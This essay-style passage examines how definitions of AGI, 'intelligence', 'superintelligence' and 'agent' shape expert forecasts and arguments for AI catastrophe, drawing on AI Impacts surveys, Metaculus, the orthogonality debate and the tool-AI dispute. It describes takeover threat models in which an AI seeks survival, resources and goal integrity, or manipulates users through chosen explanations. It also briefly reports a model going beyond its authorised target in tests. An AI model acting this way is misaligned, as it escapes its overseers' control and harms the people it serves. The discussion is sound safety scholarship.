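Another dispute is about the replacement of workers, the subject of the charter's definition. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter of AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. That could mean that he and Astra will take the place of several workers, or just that he will get more done. Halperin looks for the answer in economic growth and interest rates. He expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard", whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have talked about annual growth of 5%, 10% or more. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021,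 which he puts down partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. Altman and Amodei could reply that investors are slow to notice. If they and Halperin are all talking about the same years, they disagree about growth whatever any of them means by "AGI".

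## How far do forecasts move when only the definition changes?

Disputes over when AGI will arrive are harder to sort out than disputes over whether it already has, because the people involved may expect different futures as well as define the term differently. If one forecaster says 2028 and another says 2044, their definitions could account for all, some or none of the 16-year gap.

### One timetable, two dates

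In a hypothetical case, two professional AI forecasters, Ada and Ben, have compared forecasts and expect the same four milestones in the same years.

| Milestone | Year that both expect |
|---|---|
| Software does most office work as well as a typical employee | 2028 |
| Software learns an unfamiliar office job as fast as a new recruit | 2033 |
| Robots fix the plumbing in houses they have never seen | 2038 |
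| Machines can do every paid job better and more cheaply than people | 2044 |

A journalist asks Ada and Ben when AGI will arrive. Ada uses "AGI" for the first of the four milestones and says 2028, while Ben uses it for the last and says 2044. The journalist writes that experts are sixteen years apart. If she had asked them to date each milestone without using the word "AGI", they would have given the same four dates. They would also give a student the same career advice. Their dispute is verbal, and clarifying "AGI" resolves it. They might still disagree about which milestone would make AI dangerous, but their different dates for "AGI" are no evidence that they do.

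### The same researchers, two questions

Forecasters rarely publish a full timetable, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their forecasts comes from definitions. A survey that AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran in October 2023 avoids this problem. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two versions of the survey's main question.

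One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

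The 1,714 usable answers about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 about occupations gave the same chance by 2116. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, describes the same pattern in two earlier rounds.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
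| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier than the date for tasks. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to the two questions, so the gap can't come from different beliefs about AI in the two groups. If 40% of the researchers expected rapid progress, about 40% of each group would too, because the groups were large. Had the people who answered about tasks received the other question, their answers would also have centred on roughly 2116. The gap must therefore come from what the survey showed each group.

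The figure of 69 years is less certain than it looks, because the date of 2116 depends on curves that the survey team fitted to the answers. Half of the respondents in each group never gave a date, and instead estimated the chance of success within fixed periods, the longest of which was 50 years for occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which are safer to rely on and also show a large gap. Among people asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The gap is much smaller for a 10% chance, which the survey's curves reach in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The choice of question therefore matters less to someone who worries mainly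 about AI arriving too soon to prepare for.

Random assignment doesn't explain why answers varied widely within each group. Excluding the highest and lowest 15% of answers, the predicted time until a 50% chance ranged from 7 to 50 years for tasks and from 20 to 200 years for occupations. Adamczewski calculated the probability of full automation by 2100 implied by each person's answers, and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The two clusters could reflect opposite expectations or different readings of the question, and we can't tell which from the survey.

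The results are now three years old, and researchers' expectations have probably changed a good deal since. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024, with results "coming soon". The following April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. The age of the results matters little here, because the comparison is between two questions that AI Impacts asked in the same month.

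### Two concepts, or unsteady answers?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they don't conclude that researchers have a different event in mind for each question. The former employee's best guess is that the gap comes from what people imagine a "task" to be. They may think of something narrow and well specified, like transcribing a recording, whereas a job also includes vague responsibilities that nobody has written down. Or they may count only mental work as tasks but include physical work in occupations. Either way, a researcher could consistently expect machines to do every "task" decades before they could do every job.

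Some people may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has happened to the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake when it describes the question as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", because respondents were told to disregard deployment.

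The two versions also differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The former employee doubts that this made much difference, because few people read survey questions so closely. The preceding questions may have had more effect. Before giving a date for full automation, people asked about jobs had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably led them to give a later date. Many of those asked about tasks had just considered things like folding laundry or writing simple Python code.

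In that case the survey would have found a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it asks. There is good evidence that these researchers are prone to such effects. Grace and colleagues asked some people to name the year for a given probability and others to name the probability for a given year, using the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away, twice as long. Asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the wait, from 24 years to 93. That gap appears under both methods, so the choice of method can't explain it. But people with a settled timetable in mind, like Ada and Ben, would have given about the same answer under either method.

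Another comparison suggests that researchers don't follow definitions closely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with an easier threshold, in which machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should happen sooner than machines doing everything better than anyone. Yet the median date was 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), almost exactly what AI Impacts got for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. The samples were different, so this is only a hint, but the easier threshold seems not to have changed the forecast, even though rewording a threshold in a way that shouldn't have changed its difficulty moved forecasts by decades.

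A wording effect therefore doesn't show that researchers hold two concepts. They may instead have no firm view about either event and be reacting to the impression each phrase gives. Adamczewski notes that, strictly speaking, one might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". The former employee suggests putting both questions to the same people, which would help to tell these possibilities apart. By Hirsch's charity to retraction, a researcher with two concepts would keep both dates and explain the difference, perhaps by saying that a nurse's job is more than a list of tasks. One who had only reacted to the wording would see that the dates conflict and take one of them back.

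The answer affects how to report the survey. Adamczewski treats the two versions as one question in two framings and pools them, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling makes sense if both phrases describe the same event, but if they don't, 2073 is not a forecast for either event. He pools them partly because writers otherwise choose the number they like. He checked twenty articles that cite the survey and found that seven gave a date for either event, six of which gave only the earlier date.

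Suppose one columnist writes that researchers expect AGI by 2047 and another writes that they expect it by 2116, both correctly citing the same survey. Once each says which survey question the date comes from, they no longer disagree about what researchers expect. They may still disagree about which question is closer to what matters for safety, and that is a better argument to have. The wording about tasks resembles the usual definitions of AGI, but a system that could do every narrow task and still not replace an AI researcher would fall short of what most people in AI safety worry about.

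### Fixed lists of tests

Forecasting platforms try to leave less room for interpretation by listing in advance what would count. Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, has a question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another, with stricter criteria, about the first general AI system. To meet the stricter criteria, a system must pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a detailed model car, average at least 90% on an exam covering many academic subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

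In late July 2026, Metaculus's central forecast was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger. This gap of about three years is much smaller than the survey's 69, but both dates are also much closer. The stronger milestone was still about four times as far away as the weaker one, roughly the same ratio as in the survey, though this may be a coincidence. Metaculus doesn't assign people to questions at random, so part of the gap could come from different people forecasting on each question.

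Fixed criteria are more useful for following one question over time. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that the forecast for the stronger question was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. By July 2026 it had moved to 2030. The criteria stayed the same, so a change in the meaning of "general AI" can't explain the 25-year shift. The forecasters changed their minds about AI, or new forecasters with different views joined them.

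A system may pass every test on a list without being what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small prediction market, put the chance at 76% that its creator won't be comfortable using the term for whatever system settles Metaculus's stronger question. So Metaculus users can agree about when a system will pass the tests and still argue, once it does, about whether AGI has arrived.

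### When the dates agree

Two people can also give the same date for AGI but disagree about what will happen, which is the reverse of Ada and Ben's case. Carla and Dev both say that AGI will arrive in 2032. Carla means that software will do most office work by then, and she doesn't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2060. Dev means that machines will be able to do every job by 2032, and expects software to do most office work in 2027. Their forecasts are five years apart for office work and 28 years apart for every job. Their agreement is verbal, like that of Yudkowsky's futurists, and clarifying the word reveals a substantive dispute. A poll that asked only for the year of "AGI" would count Carla and Dev as agreeing and Ada and Ben as disagreeing.

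Longer descriptions don't always prevent this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with a paragraph or more for each. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. A critic objected that this was already close to AGI and that people who expected less had no option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. These people and the critic had read the same text, and they could go through it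 one ability at a time to find out whether they disagreed about AI or about what the text meant.

The institute had also asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the results, at first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. After critics pointed out that these figures weren't probabilities of the scenarios, the institute corrected the wording to predicted shares of the panel.

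Two panellists could both answer 23% for "rapid" and believe different things. One might be sure what AI will be able to do in 2030 and expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid progress, in which case she is predicting how people will use a word. The other might be unsure what AI will be able to do, and see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody will call them rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will.

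The panel also answered questions that left much less to interpretation, such as what the best score would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 14% for 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the experts appear to have badly underestimated how fast models were improving, and a better definition would not have helped them.

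## Does the argument for catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses?

People who use "AGI" in different senses can misunderstand each other, but a word can also change its meaning within a single argument, which philosophers call equivocation. For example, someone might argue that Dr Patel is a doctor and doctors can prescribe antibiotics, so Dr Patel can prescribe antibiotics. If Patel is a historian, the first premise is true only if "doctor" means someone with a doctorate, and the second only if it means a physician. No single sense of the word makes both premises true, so they don't support the conclusion.

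One person can equivocate alone, but an equivocation can easily start a verbal dispute, which takes at least two people. If someone argues that Patel can prescribe antibiotics because she is a doctor, one listener may object that she isn't a doctor and another may insist that she is, though both know that she wrote her doctoral thesis on medieval shipping. Pointing out the equivocation settles their dispute, but it doesn't prove that Patel can't prescribe antibiotics, because she may also have gone to medical school.

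*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. It concludes that this argument fails to show that AI threatens our existence, not that AI is safe.

### Two premises and two definitions

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. If both premises are true, a superintelligent AI might want something incompatible with our survival, and we couldn't stop it.

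Müller and Cannon accept each premise on the reading they think is right, but they think the right reading of "intelligence" differs between the premises. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. He leaves open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. Müller and Cannon take him to mean general intelligence, the kind that people have, but more of it. But when Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in 2012, he used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. This instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to given ends, and it doesn't require reflecting on those ends.

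People can reflect on their goals. Someone who grew up believing that she should count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of her life, and stop. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon doubt that general intelligence is compatible with every goal. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold for only that part of such a mind, and the other part could still change its goals.

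Müller and Cannon also doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would get out of control. Programs like AlphaGo play Go far better than any person, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. In a well-known thought experiment by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess works out that it needs to survive, get more processors and secure its electricity supply. It might even decide to kill everyone who could interfere. To get that far, it has to work out what is relevant beyond the chessboard, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

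Müller and Cannon's best illustration is a superintelligent Go player. In the standard story, it can work out that it would win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the same player apparently can't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it.

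### Using one sense throughout

Müller and Cannon mark the two senses with subscripts, much as Chalmers recommends, and look for a reading on which the argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

| Sense of "intelligence" in the singularity claim | Sense in the orthogonality thesis | Is the argument valid? | What its defenders must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Instrumental | No | That the two premises can be joined |
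| General | General | Yes | That a mind able to reflect on its goals could still have almost any goal |
| Instrumental | Instrumental | Yes | That a system that never revises its ends could escape human control |

Both consistent readings also need the linking premise that humanity is at risk if there is a realistic prospect of a system that is out of our control and can have any goal. Müller and Cannon supplied this premise, which few people would deny, when they invited criticism of the paper on an online forum.

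In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defends the instrumental reading. Suppose a very capable AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Instrumental intelligence is by definition the ability to achieve goals, so an AI with enough of it could do whatever making paperclips required, including getting past anyone who tried to stop it. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

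A reader on the forum similarly asked why an instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize resources. Müller and Cannon answered that such a system would be very limited. They said it would need to be fairly general to become dangerous, and that orthogonality would no longer hold once it was that general.

But "instrumental" covers two separate features here, namely how widely a system searches for means and whether it ever changes its ends. A chess program and Häggström's paperclip maker both keep their ends, but the chess program searches narrowly, while the paperclip maker considers anything in the world that might help. The examples of AlphaGo and the foot soldier show that narrow search isn't very dangerous, but not that a system that searches widely must also start to revise its ends. Müller and Cannon come close to accepting this when they suggest that there may be a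 continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that engineers might find a design in the middle.

The argument is therefore valid on the instrumental reading, but the substantive question remains whether a system that never revises its ends could outmanoeuvre people. One reason for doubt is that outmanoeuvring people requires understanding their intentions and morals, which Müller and Cannon suspect would have to include ethical reflection. But a confidence trickster has to understand guilt and gratitude very well, and needn't feel bound by either. Recent systems also search far more widely than AlphaGo. When GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's tests, it seems to have left the frame its users had set while still working on the task they had given it. This is some evidence that a system can look beyond its frame without questioning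 its ends, though doing so in a test is far from defeating people who are trying to keep control.

### Reflecting on a goal and being moved to change it

The general reading is harder to defend, because on that reading the AI can reflect on its goals as well as any philosopher. Müller and Cannon list four things a defender might say about such an AI: that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but doesn't, that it reflects on them but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the revision. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

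Häggström agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals, since Bostrom's definition requires it to be able to do what we can. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal, because he counts something as an AI's goal only if the AI acts towards it. He isn't sure how often it would reflect, but he denies that reflection would usually change its final goals.

Suppose the paperclip maker considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by its current standard, which is how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its goal would usually produce more, so it would usually keep it. Häggström calls preserving one's current goal "goal integrity" and includes it among the instrumental goals that almost any capable agent would have, along with survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

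He does allow for exceptions. A more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then rewrite its goal, because this would lead to more paperclips.

This also explains the line that Müller and Cannon found arbitrary. The Go player can consider the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them. If "better" means "more likely to win at Go", the claim is false, all else being equal, and a very intelligent player will reject it for that reason. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the player can agree and still not care. Similarly, a vegetarian can work out which steak her guest will enjoy most without wanting any herself.

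Müller and Cannon's exchange with readers on the forum depended on the same distinction. They interpreted the orthogonality thesis to mean that an AI can't consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that the thesis is only about what moves an agent, not what it can consider. This part of the dispute was verbal, and clarifying the thesis resolves it. Bostrom's wording supports the reader's interpretation, since it is about which goals an agent can have, and an agent can consider a moral claim without making it a goal.

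They can still disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent agent that recognised a moral truth would be moved by it. Häggström points out that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is not enough to show that such an agent would act morally. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to discover the moral truth (he calls this moral cognitivism), and discovering it must compel the agent to act accordingly (moral internalism). He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". One of the forum's readers, a moral realist, accepted the orthogonality thesis by rejecting moral internalism, and thought that an AI could learn that making paperclips was wrong and carry on making them.

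The best argument for the package comes from cases where a goal seems irrational in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a mild ache on any other day. He may be excellent at finding means to his ends, but his reasoning seems flawed, and perhaps a much more intelligent mind would notice the same mistake in itself. Immanuel Kant thought greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it, while David Hume denied this. Someone who sides with Hume will probably call the man's preference strange but not mistaken.

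Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but admits that his own argument has "a bit of circularity". He had said that if an AI gave up paperclips for a worthier goal, paperclips were never really its final goal. That argument assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the Tall Order would rule out. Even if the Tall Order were true, it wouldn't guarantee our safety. Bostrom suggests that if the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a moral AI might replace us with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

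Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström is partly verbal, but clarifying "intelligence" wouldn't end it. They can agree about which abilities are instrumental and still disagree about whether an AI that understood ethics would tend to act ethically. Müller and Cannon have shown that defenders of the argument should state their answer to this question. The argument already contains an answer, goal integrity, though it would have none if its premises were about unrelated abilities. Goal integrity is a good answer as long as no moral truth can motivate an agent that doesn't already care about it.

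### Possible goals and likely goals

Even after people agree on what "intelligence" means, they may read the orthogonality thesis in at least three ways:

- *Possibility*: almost any level of intelligence could exist together with almost any final goal.
- *Serious chance*: the very capable systems that people actually build may well have harmful goals.
- *Independence*: a system's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals.

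Bostrom's words "in principle" fit the first reading. But he also describes intelligence and goals as orthogonal axes, and many people understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which suggests the third. These readings differ greatly, because knowing that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible tells us very little about how likely it is. Developers also choose what to build, and most of them don't want to build something that will kill them.

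Some people argue that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly be hostile because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. This follows only if developers' methods pick goals more or less at random, or miss the safe ones for some other reason. The possibility reading, on which a very intelligent AI could have harmful goals, gives no reason to believe either. It counters the view that a very intelligent AI is bound to be kind, but doesn't show how likely an unkind one is.

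Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He grants that an AI could master moral philosophy and never use it to question an instruction to make paperclips, but he doesn't think this is trivially true. He and Bostrom can therefore agree about the thesis as Bostrom stated it. Once the thesis is clarified, their dispute is about how likely such an AI is, which depends mostly on how people train AI systems and very little on the concept of intelligence.

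The singularity claim has a similar ambiguity. Müller and Cannon wrote that superintelligent AI "would be" out of control, and a reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. They replied that they had meant "definitely", but conceded that the argument might not need so strong a claim. On the weakest reading of both premises, the argument shows that the probability of catastrophe is above zero. Häggström is content with that conclusion, because the Tall Order could lower the probability, but not to zero while we remain uncertain about it. He separately estimates the probability over the next hundred years at around 10%. He bases that figure on a book-length case, which he needs because no claim about what is merely possible could support it.

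Häggström also describes positions between orthogonality and the Tall Order, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI that revises its goals over time may eventually settle on one. Orthogonality implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it would always settle on the one morality requires. There might instead be a few dozen stable goals, some good for us and some terrible, and we would then need to start the AI close enough to a good one. Someone with this view would find it odd to be asked whether they are for or against orthogonality.

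### Superintelligence, capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to drop the word "superintelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the concept, as usually understood, is incoherent. One difficulty is that Bostrom's definition compares a system with "humans", and what humans can do depends on their tools. We can do far more than our ancestors could ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains. If "humans" means people without tools, pocket calculators already beat them at arithmetic. If it means people with every available tool, including AI, then each improvement in AI may also raise the standard AI has to meet.

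This is a good reason to say which humans one means, but "incoherent" seems too strong. Bostrom could specify a system that, working alone, does better in virtually every domain than the best teams of people working without it. Such a system may be impossible, but the description makes sense. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", which allows for a definition that is coherent but describes something impossible.

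Narayanan and Kapoor propose to talk about capability and power instead of intelligence. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A program that picks investments better than any banker has a capability, and it gains power when a bank lets it trade without approval. The worry about superintelligence is then that AI systems will grow more capable, that their capabilities will bring them power, and that people will lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, and they want to prevent the loss of control by limiting the power that people give to capable systems.

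Here the method of elimination leaves a disagreement about whether people can keep very capable AI systems from gaining dangerous power. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, and that it doesn't look especially hard. An opponent could reply that getting power is itself a capability. A system good enough at persuasion could talk the bank into giving it access, and Häggström would expect almost any capable system to seek more resources. The distinction remains useful, but it can't by itself show that capability won't lead to power.

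Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that evolution on the savannah never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think we are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never thought of human ability as fixed by biology, and that they meant trained teams with simple software.

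We can distinguish *bare ability*, what people can do without modern training or tools, from *equipped ability*, what trained teams can do with modern tools. Alexander's point about evolution concerns bare ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it because their prediction concerns equipped ability. That part of the exchange was a verbal dispute, but they may well still disagree about the world once they separate the two kinds of ability. They could test the remaining disagreement by having an AI system and a well-equipped team forecast the same hundred elections.

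Alexander's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, however, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply to their essay, predicts that AI will enter such a loop within two to ten years. He expects the results to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Whether the loop will happen is a question whose answer would change Alexander's view of the main issue, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to such a loop, and that it wouldn't produce superintelligence anyway, because many limits on building and using AI lie outside the system, such as the need for permission to run a hospital.

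If AI started to improve itself quickly next year, Alexander would feel vindicated, but Narayanan and Kapoor might not change their minds. The two sides disagree about whether any improvement in a system's design could make it capable enough to get around the outside limits. They can argue about this without the word "intelligence", so clarifying the word changes what they are arguing about but leaves a large substantive disagreement.

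The dispute over whether AI is "normal" is more verbal. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about several things, including the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it. It objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. But Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They could accept that AI will change human life profoundly and still call it normal. The reply also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of understating the change, so the two sides may still disagree about how large it will be even after clarifying what "normal" means.

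Narayanan and Kapoor's camp agrees with Alexander's on more than their vocabularies suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint statement by Kapoor and others from the two camps, accepts that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is unsolved. It recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. People can support both measures whether they fear a superintelligence or think the word is meaningless.

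## What do people disagree about when they disagree over whether an AI is an agent?

The second step in the argument for catastrophe is that very capable AI systems are agents with goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that they don't have to be. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded. His objection, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, started a long argument about "tool AI", partly over what counts as a tool and partly over what people would build.

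### Tools and oracles

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. In general, he wrote, a tool calculates which action would do best by some measure and explains the calculation to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Google Maps has nothing to gain from tricking anyone, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect that an AGI that ran in the same way would trick people.

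Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* calls the proposed system a "planning Oracle" and argues that it would look much like an agent on the inside. It would need a model of the world, some grasp of what the user wants, and a way to search through too many plans to check one by one. It would also have to decide what to tell the user. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible moves, so any useful explanation has to leave out nearly all of it. If the system selects explanations by their results, it can choose a harmful one. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and the prediction comes true because he reads it and kills himself, which also gets rid of the disease at no cost.

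Another commenter applied Yudkowsky's own technique to the dispute, asking *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* if nobody may use either word. Without those words, Karnofsky's claim is that a program would be much safer if it showed people plans, never carried them out, and didn't choose what to show based on how it would affect the reader. Yudkowsky could accept that, but he doubted that anyone knew how to specify such a program, and complained that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a design. The two were therefore imagining different systems. Karnofsky defined his tool as having no motive to manipulate people, while Yudkowsky's Oracle chooses its words for the results they will produce.

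So clarifying "tool" turns this part of their dispute into an engineering question about whether people can build a very capable planner that doesn't choose its explanations for their effect on the user. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks they can. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that a system can work out what would follow from each of a client's options without also trying to influence the client's choice. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the same dispute, raises the further difficulty that a system built only to answer questions could get more of them right by making the world easier to predict.

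### What people built

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how future AI would work. Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without asking for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without suggesting the change to the driver, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. In his view, asking a person is usually not worth the trouble.

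Karnofsky's forecast seemed right at first. The first version of ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject but did nothing until somebody typed a question, so a system can be very general without acting on its own. He was also right that software can keep calculating and acting separate, but that separation made it easy for developers to add the acting by connecting models to web browsers and command lines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) mentions that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025. As of late 2026, coding systems work for a day or more without anyone approving each step, and the forecast has failed. Karnofsky had allowed that people might build agents in a race for power, but he thought they would be defying conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed. Many companies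 instead built agents openly, to sell a product that saves people work.

Drexler's view is harder to assess. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating, designing and developing further services, each with a bounded task. Agents are one class of service, and he denies that progress depends on them. Someone who books a flight through an AI agent or gives a coding system a bug to fix by tomorrow is buying a service in this sense, so the spread of agents doesn't refute Drexler. It does count against his claim that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value", since many people now pay for a model that can attempt almost any office task. He also expected competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and having an agent fix software for a day doesn't test that.

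Drexler accepts that an individual service can be an agent, and that such services could help somebody build a dangerous one. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether dividing the work into bounded tasks removes most of the danger, and they would still disagree if they settled what "agent" and "service" mean. Yudkowsky thinks that any system good enough to out-plan humanity brings much the same problems, however people package it.

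### Seven accounts of agency

AI researchers generally require much less of an agent than people who study human behaviour do, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts anything as an agent if we can view it as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, use the word about as broadly, for anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whatever rule it follows.

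Companies usually use "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop. Given a task, the model picks a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and picks again, until it judges that the task is done. Even this usage is loose. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compiled the features of "agentic AI" from 21 scholarly works, and listed workflow optimisation as a feature from one of them, although that work mentioned only task management.

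Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a calculation instead. It builds on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. An observer watches what a system does and compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve some goal. Let *D* be the probability that the device explanations, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and *G* the same for the goal explanations. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

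probability that the system is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

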